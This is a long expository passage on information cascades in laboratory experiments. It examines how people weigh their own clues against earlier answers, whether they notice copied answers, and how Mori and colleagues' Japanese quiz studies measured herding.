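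The two sides also disagree about why players do better after unanimous guesses. Weizsäcker argues that such evidence is easier to read. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues find that it is worth more, and that players respond to its value. They also cite their own experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which players showed almost no bias towards their own clues. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend on the game, and perhaps on how much practice players get, which is a reason to be careful about treating either threshold as a fixed feature of people.

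### What a threshold of 2 to 1 does to a group

The threshold makes a large difference when clues are weak, but little with Anderson and Holt's urns, where a player who draws a contrary ball and sees a lead of two already has odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the leading answer. Suppose an urn has five balls of one kind and four of the other, so that q = 5/9 and each clue multiplies the odds by 1.25. The table shows how a player with a contrary clue should judge each lead if everyone before her followed their own clue.

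| Lead | Odds that the leading option is right | Chance that it is right | Perfect reasoner | Someone who needs 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | Follows her clue | Follows her clue |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1 | 55.6% | Joins | Follows her clue |
| 3 | 1.56 to 1 | 61.0% | Joins | Follows her clue |
| 4 | 1.95 to 1 | 66.1% | Joins | Follows her clue |
| 5 | 2.44 to 1 | 70.9% | Joins | Joins |

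If earlier answers lead by five against her own clue, her clue offsets one of them, and the remaining four give odds of 1.25⁴, or 2.44 to 1. A lead of four falls just short of her threshold. At the lower threshold of 0.61 that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found, a lead of three would be almost exactly enough.

Before she draws her ball, a player who always follows it has a 55.6% chance of being right, whatever the counts. If she joined the majority instead, her chance would be 61.0% with a lead of two, 66.1% with a lead of three and 70.9% with a lead of four. At a lead of four, following her own ball lowers her chance of being right by about 15 percentage points.

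Her choice still reveals her clue, however, and the next person can use it. If everybody is a perfect reasoner, clues stop reaching the group after about four people on average, and it ends up right 61.0% of the time. If everybody waits for a lead of five, an average of nearly 23 people act on their own clues before copying starts. The group then ends up right with probability

1 / (1 + 0.8⁵) = 75.3%,

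where 0.8 is the ratio of a wrong clue's probability to a right one's.

The third to eleventh members of the stubborn group are less accurate than they would be among perfect reasoners, but everyone from the twelfth onwards is more accurate. With 19 or more members, the stubborn group gives more right answers in total. This is the reverse of Banerjee's externality, because each person who sticks to a weak clue does worse herself but leaves those after her better informed.

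The calculation holds only if everyone is stubborn in the same way and knows that the others are too. A perfect reasoner who joined such a group late would do very well by choosing whichever answer was ahead, however small its lead. If she wrongly took the others for perfect reasoners, she would treat a lead of four answers as worth only two clues, but she would still follow it.

### Why people hold on to their own clue

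Some players may stick to their own clues because doing so helps the people after them. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of altruism among economists' explanations, along with mistrust of other people's ability, overconfidence in one's own, and error. Most of these can't apply when people see others' clues directly instead of inferring them from choices, so Conlon and colleagues showed people the clues.

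Researchers asked 500 people in Chennai to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. In one condition, people drew two sets of balls themselves. In another, they drew one set and a partner drew the other, and the two could talk before guessing. Partners shared the winnings, so neither had a reason to hide anything. People's guesses responded 54% less to the balls their partner had drawn than to their own. They responded 87% less when the experimenter told them exactly what the partner had drawn, and in a second experiment they still responded 41% less when they sat beside the partner and watched.

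A larger online experiment with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States found a much smaller gap of 17%. It shrank to 4%, too small to distinguish from zero, when people no longer had to click a button to draw their "own" balls. People seem to value a clue partly because they did something to get it. In the debriefing, 77% said they had treated both sets of balls alike, but they responded 15% less to their partner's.

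We can translate these gaps roughly into thresholds, though guessing a number of balls is a different task from choosing between two urns. Suppose a player in the 2/3 urn game discounts other people's evidence by some percentage and otherwise reasons correctly. With a discount of 17%, she would contradict her own ball only once the true odds against it passed about 1.15 to 1. The threshold would be about 1.6 to 1 with a discount of 41%, and 2.3 to 1 with a discount of 54%. The Chennai results are large enough to account for the whole bias in the urn games, but the online result is not.

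People also sometimes follow others too readily. In an experiment by Cavatorta and colleagues, players saw only how many others had invested, and some ignored a favourable clue and declined to invest. In a large group, that mistake costs almost nothing.

### Information or authority?

In Anderson and Holt's urn game, players announced their guesses in front of the group, so some may have gone along just to avoid standing out. Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, instead gave 40 students in Basel a questionnaire about the same urns, with no group present to please. Each of its 24 scenarios described the guesses of up to three hypothetical earlier players and the ball the student had drawn. The student then chose an urn and estimated the chance of being right.

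The students did follow others. When two earlier people had chosen one urn and a student's ball favoured the other, 71% joined the two. After three such choices, 80% did, although a perfect reasoner would have known that the third person was copying the first two. When the evidence was balanced, students went with their own ball about 80% of the time. They had no one to impress, so these results are hard to explain unless they treated others' guesses as information slightly less reliable than their own.

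Schöbel and colleagues used a modified version of Bayes' rule to measure how much less weight students gave to clues inferred from other people than to their own. They worked with the logarithm of the odds, where clues add instead of multiplying, and gave each inferred clue a weight of β and the student's own clue a weight of 2 − β. A perfect reasoner has β = 1. They estimated β at 0.78 from the students' choices, so a student's own clue had a weight of 1.22 and counted for about as much as 1.6 clues from other people. With these weights, a student would be undecided when the true odds were about 1.5 to 1 against what her own ball suggested, close to the threshold of 1.6 to 1 in the reanalysis by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues.

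The model also predicted how sure the students would be, though it was fitted only to their choices. When a student sees two guesses that contradict her own ball, the chance that those guesses are right is 67%. With these weights, the model predicts that she will feel about 56% sure that they are right, and the students said 54% on average.

A second study gave another 40 students the same problem in a medical setting. Each played an assistant physician deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. A symptom replaced the ball, again with an accuracy of 2/3, and the earlier guesses were diagnoses in the patient's record, some from other assistant physicians and some from the medical director. The instructions stated that both were right two times out of three when they judged alone, so the director's diagnosis was worth no more than an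 assistant's.

The students gave the director's diagnosis more weight all the same, 1.12 against 0.85 for a colleague's diagnosis and 1.03 for their own symptom. The difference is clearest when a single earlier diagnosis contradicts the symptom, which leaves the odds even. In that case, 70% of the students stayed with their symptom if the diagnosis came from another assistant, and 37.5% did if it came from the director. Half the students or more might therefore copy a director's diagnosis at once, and the next assistant to read the record would find two diagnoses based on one symptom.

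Schöbel and colleagues interpret this as normative influence, a deference to rank that is unrelated to accuracy. But the students may not have fully believed that a medical director is no better than an assistant, since real directors usually have more experience. In that case they were still following for information, but overestimated how good it was. Schöbel and colleagues acknowledge that a person might also follow a director for other reasons, such as wanting approval or not wanting to undermine someone responsible for the decision.

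Even when no director was involved, students in the hospital study relied less on their own clue than those in the urn study. They gave their own symptom 1.2 times as much weight as a colleague's diagnosis, while urn players gave their own ball 1.6 times as much weight as another player's guess. In balanced cases with only assistants in the record, 57% of choices followed the symptom, compared with 80% for the ball in the urn study. The odds were the same in both studies, so the scenario affected how much people trusted each other.

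## Do people notice that earlier answers were copied?

The next assistant to read that record should check whether the second diagnosis is only a copy of the first. This matters more as the number of answers grows. Suppose ten players in the urn game, where q = 2/3, have all guessed urn A. If each player followed their own ball, every guess would double the odds, making them 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of A. But if the players reason perfectly, only the first two guesses reveal a ball and the other eight are copies, so the right odds are 4 to 1. Someone who counted all ten guesses as separate clues would be 99.9% sure of A when they should be 80% sure.

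Economists call the first reading redundancy neglect. An ordinary urn game can hardly detect it, because it rarely changes anyone's choice. A player who draws a "b" ball after ten guesses of A should still guess A, because the odds favour it by 2 to 1. If she neglects the copying, she puts the odds at 512 to 1 and makes the same guess. The mistake changes her choice only when she has stronger evidence than a single ball. Suppose she has a clue that favours B and is right 90% of the time, which is worth odds of 9 to 1. The earlier guesses are really worth only 4 to 1 in favour of A, so she should choose B, at odds of 2.25 to 1. If she neglects the copying, she counts them as 1,024 to 1 and chooses A.

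*Fragility of information cascades* reports an experiment of this kind, in which some players had better clues than others. When a cascade contradicted their clues, the better-informed players broke it only a third of the time, and only 15% of the time once five or more people had made the same guess. Players' stated confidence in the leading option kept rising with each further guess, although in the basic model it should stop rising after the second.

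### How far people reason about other people's reasoning

To discount the eight copies, a player has to consider how the copiers chose their guesses. If she doesn't think about the others at all, she uses only her own ball. With one step of reasoning, she assumes that everyone else used only their own ball, so she treats ten guesses as evidence from ten balls. She needs a second step to see that the third player had seen two guesses of A and would have guessed A with either ball.

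Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, estimated how many such steps people take. They changed the urn game by making the clue optional and charging a small fee for it. The first player should buy one. The second should not, because copying the first makes her right two times out of three, and a ball of her own could at most produce a tie, which would not improve her chance. The third should work out that the second bought nothing, so the two earlier guesses reflect only one ball, and she should not buy one either. If everyone reasons this way, even ten identical guesses reflect one ball, and the odds that they are right are only 2 to 1.

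Players bought far too many clues. Kübler and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model that let the error rate differ at each step of reasoning. They found that people's inferences became noisier with each step and that people reasoned through only a few steps. Buying a clue is therefore partly a sign of mistrust, since a player who doubts the others' reasoning has a reason to pay for her own evidence.

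Players appeared to count the guesses for each urn, ignore the order, and give each guess less weight than it deserved. Ignoring the order makes people too sure and underweighting makes them too cautious, so at some counts the two errors cancel. Someone who counts all ten guesses but lets each one multiply the odds by only 1.15, instead of 2, reaches 4 to 1, as a perfect reasoner would. With two guesses she would be too cautious, at 1.3 to 1, and with thirty she would be too sure, at 64 to 1. One accurate answer is therefore little evidence of whether a person has noticed the copying.

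### An experiment with numbers instead of guesses

In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) asked people for numerical answers, so that counting a clue twice would produce a visible error. A computer simulated 100 coin tosses for each of 168 students at University College London, and the student's private clue was the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each student saw the earlier answers but not the clues behind them, and had to estimate the sum of all the earlier clues plus her own. This takes only addition and subtraction, not probability theory. She could earn up to £24, less 25p for each unit of error.

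In half of the sessions, students answered one at a time. Each entry should then include all the clues up to that point, so the next student only has to add her own clue to the latest entry. In the other half, four students answered at once, without seeing each other's entries. The sample screens for the two versions show the same four entries, −8, −10, −6 and 6, to a student whose own clue is 2. If the four students answered one at a time, the last entry is the sum of their clues, and the right answer is 6 + 2 = 8. If they answered at once, each entry is a single clue, the four add up to −18, and the right answer is −18 + 2 = −16.

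Students who answered one at a time earned £18.25 on average, compared with £16.99 if they had relied only on their own clues. Three quarters of them added their clue to the latest entry. But 72% of the entries that missed the target were off in the direction of over-counting, and students would have earned slightly more if they had taken 31% less from earlier entries.

Students who answered four at a time did much worse. In the third round, each of the four second-round entries already includes all four first-round clues, so adding them up counts those clues four times. To correct for this, a student has to subtract the first-round entries three times, which moves her answer away from entries she can see. About 35% of third-round entries were right, and about 10% were right in the three rounds after that. By the sixth round, the first-round clues had nearly 20 times the influence they should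 have had, and entries averaged more than 600 above or below zero, although the true totals in most games were between 10 and 70. Students earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 by ignoring everyone else.

A few people who fail to account for copying can also mislead those who do. One student in a four-at-a-time game entered −2,046 and made the largest error of the game. Her arithmetic was perfect, but her answer would have been right only if everyone before her had also done their arithmetic correctly.

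This result may not show whether students noticed the overlap. In the sixth round, the correct formula multiplies the entries from earlier rounds by 1, −3, 9, −27 and 81. A student who realised that the entries overlapped but didn't know how to correct for it could give the same answer as one who hadn't noticed. Eyster and colleagues also concede that adding numbers may be easier or harder than judging real opinions. Their experiment does show that people seldom correct enough when the correction is difficult.

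### Neglect of copying or mistrust of others?

The urn players in the previous section needed odds of about 2 to 1 before they went against their own clue, which looks like the opposite of over-counting. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018; journal version 2021) tested the two explanations named in their title, *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, against each other. Players took turns stating the chance, from 0 to 100, that a good was worth 100 rather than 0. Each did this twice, first after seeing the earlier players' numbers and again after receiving a private clue. This let the experimenters measure separately how much weight a player gave to her own clue and to each earlier player's clue.

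The two explanations predict different weights for the earlier clues. If players neglect copying, the earliest clues should have the most influence. The second player's number already includes the first player's clue, so anyone who adds the two numbers counts that clue twice. If everyone makes this mistake, the fourth player gives the first clue a weight of 4, the second 2 and the third 1. If players are overconfident instead, they should give all the earlier clues the same weight, and less weight than their own clue.

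Angrisani and colleagues found that players gave their own clue a weight of about 1 and earlier players' clues equal weights below 1, as the overconfidence model predicts. When one person received a whole series of clues directly, that person weighted all of them correctly, so the players had trouble with learning from other people rather than with combining evidence. "Overconfidence" is a slightly misleading name for this result, since players valued their own clue correctly and gave too little weight to the others'. Angrisani and colleagues favour the explanation that people doubt whether earlier players understood their clues.

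*Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) supports that explanation. Participants made larger errors when learning from a neighbour's guess than from their own evidence, but the difference disappeared when they also saw the neighbour's ball. Doubt can't be the only cause, however, because people in the Chennai experiment by Conlon and colleagues gave too little weight even to partners' draws that they had watched.

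Eyster and colleagues and Angrisani and colleagues found similar results when people answered one at a time. The latest number then already summed up everything before it, and neither experiment found that the earliest clues had much extra influence. Severe over-counting appeared only when four people answered at once and nobody's number summed up the others. The students in the adding task mostly added correctly but took slightly too much from earlier entries, while the players who stated probabilities took too little. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that the adding task was easier, so students had more reason to trust that others had done it properly.

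A single yes-or-no answer can't sum up all the earlier ones, so the results from the four-at-a-time game may be the better guide. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) tests this more directly. Players guessed in turn, and each saw only some of the earlier guesses. Seeing others' guesses improved accuracy twice as much when players saw few of them as when they saw many. Seeing more guesses should not hurt a perfect reasoner, but it can hurt someone who neglects copying, because the more guesses she sees, the more of them depend on the same few early clues.

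Repeated information does no harm in some settings. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight guessed the colour of an urn over 20 rounds, and each person got a new ball in each round. Some groups saw everyone's balls. Others also saw everyone's past guesses, which added no information. The groups that saw the guesses were right more often, although people who didn't allow for the repetition should have done worse with them. Players relied on the guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were nearly equal and hard to compare. They could also check any guess against the balls, which someone who sees only a count of answers cannot do.

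### Longer runs do contain some information

The figure of 4 to 1 for ten identical guesses depends on everyone reasoning perfectly, and real players don't. Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Majority rules*, a review of experiments on how people use majority opinion, argue that this should change how we judge people who trust long runs. Since some players follow their own ball even when they should copy, each further guess of A is weak evidence that the player's own ball also favoured A.

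We can estimate how much evidence this is. Suppose that three in ten players follow their own ball when it contradicts an urn that leads by two or more, which is close to what Schöbel and colleagues found in their questionnaire. If A is correct, a third of players draw a ball that favours B, so 90% of all players guess A. If B is correct, two thirds draw such a ball, so 80% of all players guess A. Each further guess of A multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Eight of them raise the odds from 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

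| How someone reads ten guesses of A and none of B | Odds in favour of A | Chance that A is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone after the second player copied | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three in ten would have stuck to a contrary ball | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Everyone followed their own ball | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

The well-informed players who hesitated to break long cascades were therefore more reasonable than the basic model implies. For a player whose clue is right 90% of the time, ten identical answers pointing the other way would leave the evidence almost evenly balanced. It is also reasonable for confidence to rise during a run, if it rises slowly.

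Mercier and Morin also point out that urn players seldom follow the crowd when their own clue is the better guide. In Weizsäcker's pooled data, players in that position earned 75% of the possible rewards, compared with the 76% they would have earned with the best choice. We would expect a larger loss if people greatly overrated copied answers, but a long run of identical answers in an urn game is usually right, so trusting it too much would seldom reduce their earnings.

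### When people do spot copying

Mercier and Morin sort the evidence by the kind of cue people receive. People have repeatedly ignored correlations between opinions, whether experimenters told them that several forecasters' errors were correlated or showed them lists of past opinions that moved together. They respond much more to cues about how a particular person came to hold an opinion. In one experiment from the review, people trusted three informants more when each had separate evidence than when all three relied on the same piece, though they still gave the shared evidence too much credit. In another, everyone in one group of informants had seen the answer, while in the other group one person had seen it and passed it along a chain. Adults preferred four independent witnesses to a chain of six, but four-year-olds preferred the witnesses only when the groups were the same size.

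Even with clear cues, people don't always give repeated information less weight. In one study in the review, people gave several newspaper articles that all quoted one expert as much weight as articles that quoted different experts. They may have thought an expert several newspapers chose to quote was probably a good one.

Mercier and Morin offer an evolutionary explanation for the pattern. People have always had to judge whether a friend saw something or only heard about it, and languages have words to mark the difference, but correlation coefficients are a recent invention. The explanation fits the findings, though Mercier and Morin proposed it after the findings were known. *Treasure Hunt* reports a field experiment in which information spread by conversation. The information travelled at most two steps from its source, and the data best fitted a model in which people remember where a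 piece of information came from and avoid counting it twice.

Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025), in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, tested whether people can predict a cascade from who speaks first. They told 238 people online about a team of five choosing between a blue and a yellow model aeroplane. Four privately preferred blue, and the fifth, who spoke first, preferred yellow. For half of the participants, the first speaker was Max, who was "very popular"; for the rest, the first speaker had no name or reputation. Participants predicted what each later speaker would say and privately believe.

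When the first speaker was popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one of the others to switch to yellow in public, and 52 expected all four to switch. When he was anonymous, 46 of 120 expected at least one to switch, and 19 expected all four to. In both conditions, about three quarters expected all four to still believe in blue privately, and participants themselves favoured blue. In another experiment the dissenter spoke last, and only about 15% expected anyone else to say yellow. People therefore understand that speaking early, but not late, can sway the others.

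The participants in these two experiments could see what the team privately believed, which people rarely can. In a third experiment, 246 new participants saw only five public votes for yellow. They rated the two designs on a scale from 1 (definitely blue) to 20 (definitely yellow), and their average rating was 14.2 when the first speaker was anonymous and 12.9 when he was popular. The popular speaker made them a little more suspicious, but they still sided with the five voters. Every participant saw votes that had been cast in turn, so the experiment measures suspicion of a popular first speaker and doesn't test whether people discount votes just because the voters heard one another.

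Earlier urn studies, summarised by Richardson and colleagues, compared guesses made privately with guesses made in front of others. Xie and Hayes showed people a unanimous set of one kind or the other, and people trusted both equally. When Xie and Hayes put the two sets side by side and asked which was more informative, between 35% and 40% chose each and about a quarter saw no difference. The urns in these studies held 80% of one colour, so treating the two sets as equal is a small error. Three private guesses give odds of 4³, or 64 to 1 (98.5%), and three public ones give 4², or 16 to 1 (94.1%).

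Richardson and colleagues think people missed the copying because nothing in the urn game made them expect it. All the players were equally competent, and nobody had a reason to please anyone. According to the model Richardson and colleagues fitted to their data, participants expected a speaker to give her own opinion roughly as much weight as four other people's votes. Someone who believes this will assume that the second and third speakers in a short run are mostly saying what they think.

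### What a bare count leaves out

The counts in the Hokkaido quiz contain almost none of the cues that help people spot copying, such as who answered first or who was popular. If a student took the 9 answers for Tchaikovsky and 22 for Beethoven as 31 independent clues with q = 2/3, her odds for Beethoven, the wrong composer, would be 2¹³, or 8,192 to 1. Mercier and Morin add that written numbers are a weak cue. When political scientists tell people what percentage of the public holds a view, some move towards the majority and others away from it.

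The closest evidence comes from Cavatorta and colleagues, who showed some players only the total number of earlier investments and others at least part of the sequence. Players who only counted would have done equally well in both conditions, but those who saw the sequence did much better. People can apparently make some use of the order of earlier choices. The sequence also contains more information, though, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from recognising copies.

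People who see only the counts probably treat the answers as more independent than they are, while giving each one less weight than a separate clue would deserve. None of these experiments tests this directly. A direct test would show two groups the same count of 22 to 9, telling one group that all 31 people had answered alone and the other that each person had seen the count so far. The Hokkaido students could have guessed that the others had seen earlier counts, since they had just answered the same question themselves while looking at counts of fewer answers.

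## How does the pull of earlier answers grow as more of them are shown?

Mori and colleagues showed every student that series of screens for every question, to see how one person's answer changes as the counts cover more people. This design weakens their evidence, because the count covering the most people always came last.

### The quiz, screen by screen

In October 2010, 62 science students at Kitasato University answered 100 questions in two separate sequences of 31, seeing only answers from their own sequence. Each student sat opposite an experimenter and answered a question from memory, then answered it again after seeing the last answer, the last 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 answers in turn, and finally all of them. Students late in a sequence therefore answered each question eight times. Everyone received 2,000 yen (about $24), and the ten students with the best scores across all rounds received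 another 1,000 yen.

In 2011, 104 literature students at Hokkaido University formed two sequences of 52 and answered 120 questions on computers. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing the last 1, 5, 11 and 21 answers and finally all of them, giving up to six answers per question. Some students ran out of time, so an average of 50.8 people answered each question.

Each history length had its own chain of answers. At r = 5, a student saw what the five people before her had answered on their own r = 5 screens, not their final answers. In the "Pathétique" example, the previous student chose Tchaikovsky after seeing a single answer. She may have switched to Beethoven on her last screen, and only that last answer counts towards the 9 and 22.

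People near the front of the queue had too few predecessors to be shown the longer histories. Mori and colleagues filled these gaps with the answers those people gave after seeing everyone before them. At r = 21, the first 22 answers in each sequence, more than two fifths of the total, are copied in this way.

In the raw data, students' answers were more alike when they saw more of the earlier answers. In 2011, both sequences answered each of the 120 questions, giving 240 runs of answers. At least three quarters of the students agreed in 54 runs when they answered alone, in 95 when they saw the last five answers, and in 179 when they saw all earlier answers. In 2010, at least 22 of the 31 students agreed in 68 of 200 runs when they answered alone, in 125 when they saw the last five answers, and in 173 when they saw all earlier answers.

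This kind of agreement can build up even if each person feels only a weak pull, because every student who follows the majority adds to the count that the next one sees. To measure the pull on one person, we need to know how often people choose an option when a given share of those before them chose it.

### Separating those who know from those who follow

Counts should not move students who already know the answer, so an average over everyone understates the pull on the rest. Mori and colleagues assume that informed respondents are always right and that herders, when alone, guess right half the time. If h is the share of herders, a fraction h/2 of the group answers wrongly alone, so

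h = 2 × (error rate when answering alone).

If 30% of students get a question wrong alone, then h, the share who don't know the answer, is 60%. *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (2011) reports an early trial in which 31 people answered 200 questions and got 60% right when answering alone, which makes h 80%.

The next step is to subtract the informed respondents. Suppose h is 60%, 80% of earlier people chose the correct option, and 89 of the next 100 students choose it too. Forty of the 89 are informed and would have chosen it anyway. The other 49 are among the 60 herders, so 82% of herders copied the majority.

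Mori and colleagues wanted questions that most students could not answer, so for 2010 they picked 100 whose answers only one of the five experimenters knew. Before the 2011 quiz, they replaced the questions that had unusually low scores. A question's difficulty seems stable, since the scores from the two 2011 sequences of students had a correlation of 0.82 when the students answered alone.

### A rule for the herders

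Mori and colleagues fitted the herders' choices in 2011 with a curve:

probability of choosing an option = ½ [a · tanh(λ(x − ½)) + 1],

where x is the share of earlier people who chose that option. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape and is 0 at the centre, so a herder who sees an even split chooses either option half the time. The number λ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point, and a sets how high it can go. When students saw all earlier answers, the best fit was a = 0.761 and λ = 3.80.

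| Share of earlier people who chose the option | Chance that a herder chooses it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 100% | 86% |

If 22 of 31 earlier answers were for Beethoven, a student who had no idea would choose Beethoven about 75% of the time. Near an even split the curve has a slope of 1.45, so each extra percentage point in the majority's share raises the chance of copying it by about 1.5 points. A slope above 1 can let a crowd settle on a wrong answer. The curve flattens for large majorities and could never exceed 88%, however large λ became.

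The value of λ was smallest when students saw one earlier answer (r = 1), rose through r = 5, 11 and 21, and was highest when they saw all the earlier answers. Herders followed an 80% majority more often when it was 40 answers out of 50 than when it was four out of five.

Mori and colleagues fitted the parameter a once, from the screens that showed all earlier answers, and used that value for every other history length, so any effect of r can appear only in λ. At r = 1 the share is always 0% or 100%, so the data give the chance of copying one person but no evidence for the shape of the curve. The fit for "all" uses only students with at least 22 predecessors and averages over histories of 22 to 51 answers. The same curve fitted the 2010 quiz poorly, which Mori and colleagues attributed to its short sequences. The numbers in the table therefore describe about a hundred students at one university.

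Longer counts would pull people more strongly towards the popular answer even if λ never changed. *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* analyses herders who always join the majority they can see and toss a coin if it is tied. Suppose 60% of people choose A, and treat their answers as independent. A herder who sees one answer chooses A 60% of the time. If she sees two, both are A 36% of the time and they split 48% of the time, so she chooses A with probability 36% + 24% = 60%, the same as with one answer. With three answers the probability is 65%, with five 68%, with 11 75% and with 21 83%, because a bigger sample is more likely to show which option is ahead. In this model a crowd that sees only the last one or two answers can never get stuck on one option.

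A student who knows nothing should copy much more than the fitted rule implies. As long as some earlier students know the answer and the rest only guess or copy, the majority is more likely to be right than wrong, and she has no clue of her own to weigh against it. She should therefore join any majority, even three to two. Callander and Hörner's argument for joining the minority does not apply here, because it requires herders who almost never stray from the majority, and these herders strayed often. The pull on such a student would be complete at r = 1 and could not grow. The observed pull does grow, which suggests that herders distrust short histories, or that many of them have a faint clue that takes several answers to outweigh.

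### Longer counts or more screens?

By the last screen, a Hokkaido student had already answered the same question up to five times. We can't tell from this design how much of the change in her answer came from seeing more earlier answers and how much from the repetition. Repetition could make her stick to her answer, as Deutsch and Gerard's subjects stuck to answers they had written down, or it could make her give in after several screens in a row that favour the other option.

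Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2012; journal version 2013) describe the further session in *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment*. It used the same 120 questions with 120 new Hokkaido students, in sequences of 57 and 63. These students went straight from no counts to the counts of all earlier answers, and they responded more sharply. Near an even split the slope was about 2, so a herder who saw a 60% majority would join it roughly 70% of the time. In the raw answers, at least three quarters of the students agreed in 209 of the 240 runs once they saw the counts, compared with 179 in 2011. The two sessions had similar numbers of such runs when students answered alone, 63 and 54.

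Mori and colleagues think that gradual exposure made the 2011 students more careful about copying. But the further session also changed the order of the questions. In 2011, students finished all the screens for one question before moving on to the next, so they could easily remember their earlier answers. Mori and colleagues therefore had students in the further session answer 60 questions alone, then the same 60 with counts, and then again under a different payment scheme, before starting the other 60. These students may have copied more because they had forgotten their first answers, not because they had skipped the intermediate counts.

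The slopes are also hard to compare. In writing up the further session, Mori and colleagues decided that the tanh curve fails to capture how herders behave near an even split, and they connected the measured points with straight lines instead. The figure of 64% for a 60% majority is therefore one of the least secure in the table, and part of the gap between slopes of 1.45 and 2 may come from the curve. The raw agreement figures, which don't depend on any curve, point the same way, although the sequences in the further session were also about nine people longer.

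If repetition did hold the 2011 students back, its effect was greatest on the last screen, so the true difference between a short and a long history would be larger than the fitted values of λ suggest. A study could test this by giving different students different history lengths and having each student answer only twice.

### Do people who don't know really guess at 50%?

The assumption that people either know the answer or guess at random fails for some questions. A student who has heard of the film *Jurassic Park*, for example, may well put *Tyrannosaurus rex* in the wrong period. If the assumption held, scores far below half would be rare. Even if nobody knew the answer to any question, random guessing would leave only about five of the 240 runs in 2011 with 35% or fewer correct answers. In fact, 24 runs scored that low, although the experimenters had already removed the worst questions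 from the previous year.

Mori and colleagues deal with this by leaving out every run in which fewer than 45% of the students answered correctly when alone. This excluded 60 of the 240 runs in 2011 and 34 of the 200 in 2010.

Misleading questions can still affect the runs that Mori and colleagues kept. Suppose that 12% of students know the answer, 12% firmly remember the wrong one, and the other 76% have no idea. Half of the answers given alone are correct, so h comes out at 100%. Now suppose that the 76% always join the majority. However large the majority is, only 88% of students will side with it, because the other 12% are sure it is wrong. The fitted rule has the same ceiling. Mori and colleagues interpret a = 0.761 as the net share of herders who respond positively to the counts, but they could get the same number if every real herder followed the majority and some of the supposed herders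 firmly remembered the wrong answer. This would explain the ceiling but not the gradual rise towards it.

The value of h also doesn't distinguish faint memories from a mix of certainty and guessing. If every student has a hazy memory that is right 70% of the time, 30% of them answer wrongly when alone and h is 60%, the same as in a group where 40% are certain and 60% are clueless. But a large wrong majority might sway any of the hazy students, while the certain ones would not give way. In the further session, Mori and colleagues found 12 runs in which fewer students were right on a later screen than supposedly knew the answer. They dropped these too, leaving 167 of 240 runs. Sampling error could explain some of the 12, but this filter removes the runs that conflict most with the assumption.

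The estimate of h, the share of herders, is noisy too. With about 50 answers per run and a true h of 60%, luck in the herders' guesses typically moves the estimate by 11 percentage points. This error matters most when the majority is wrong. Suppose that only 20% of earlier people chose the correct option and 51 of the next 100 students choose it. If 40 of the students are informed, the other 11 correct answers came from the 60 herders, so 82% of herders copied the majority. If 50 are informed, only one of the 50 herders answered correctly, so 98% copied it. The published curve cannot show a difference between right and wrong majorities, because Mori and colleagues assume that both pull equally hard and pool the data.

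Mori and colleagues had the data to reduce this problem. A student who answers wrongly before seeing others' answers can't be informed, and if h is 60%, one who answers correctly is informed with probability 0.4/0.7, or 57%. They mention this in a note but subtract the same share from everyone for simplicity.

They also combine herders from easy and hard questions, which makes sense only if the pull is equally strong for both. Some evidence supports this assumption. In *Bayesian Decision Making in Human Collectives with Binary Choices*, Eguíluz, Masuda and Fernández-Gracia (2015) analysed two experiments in which people answered two-option questions with and without information about earlier answers. They found no correlation between the influence of others and the difficulty of the question.

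Members of the same research group later avoided the guessing assumption by using urns again. Between 2013 and 2015, Hino and colleagues had 307 Kitasato students guess in sequences of about 60, with a coloured ball as the private clue and q set at 5/9, 6/9, 7/9 or 8/9. But everyone saw the counts of all earlier guesses, so the experiment can't show how people respond to shorter histories.

### Varying the number and the agreement separately

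Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, ran four experiments with 255 people, nearly all students at the University of St Andrews, and varied how many others had answered and how far they agreed. In the first, people saw 20 brief pictures of apples at two sites, judged which site was richer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw other people's choices, which split 4 to 0, 5 to 3, 6 to 2, 7 to 5 or 8 to 4, and answered again. Each split came with a new problem and in random order, so group size did not depend on how many times a person had already answered.

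The experimenters made up most of the splits. They told participants that only some trials showed real answers and that only those trials affected their pay, but did not say which, so people had reason to take every trial seriously.

When the majority disagreed with someone's first answer, going from an even split to unanimity among the others multiplied the odds of switching by about 12. The number of others had a small effect, barely distinguishable from zero. In the second experiment, 57 people judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles. Agreement had almost exactly the same effect, and the number of others had no detectable effect on how often people gave in to a majority that disagreed with them.

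The number of other people did matter in a wider analysis of the second experiment, which included cases where the majority supported the participant's first answer. The share of people who disagreed with a participant had a larger effect when the group was larger. When there were 12 others and the participant had low confidence, the chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve like that of the quiz herders. The S shape disappeared when there were few others or the participant was confident. Less confident participants were more often wrong, so the people who switched most were usually those with the most to gain from switching.

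The curve in the St Andrews experiment differs from the quiz curve in that participants began to copy the opposing majority disproportionately only when it was well above half. The herders' curve from the quiz turns at exactly half because Mori and colleagues built that symmetry into it. Morgan and colleagues attribute the higher threshold to the participants' own evidence, which a majority first has to outweigh. That explanation suits people with faint memories better than people who guess at random. Morgan and colleagues also found that participants varied continuously in how much they relied on others, with no sign of separate types of conformists and mavericks.

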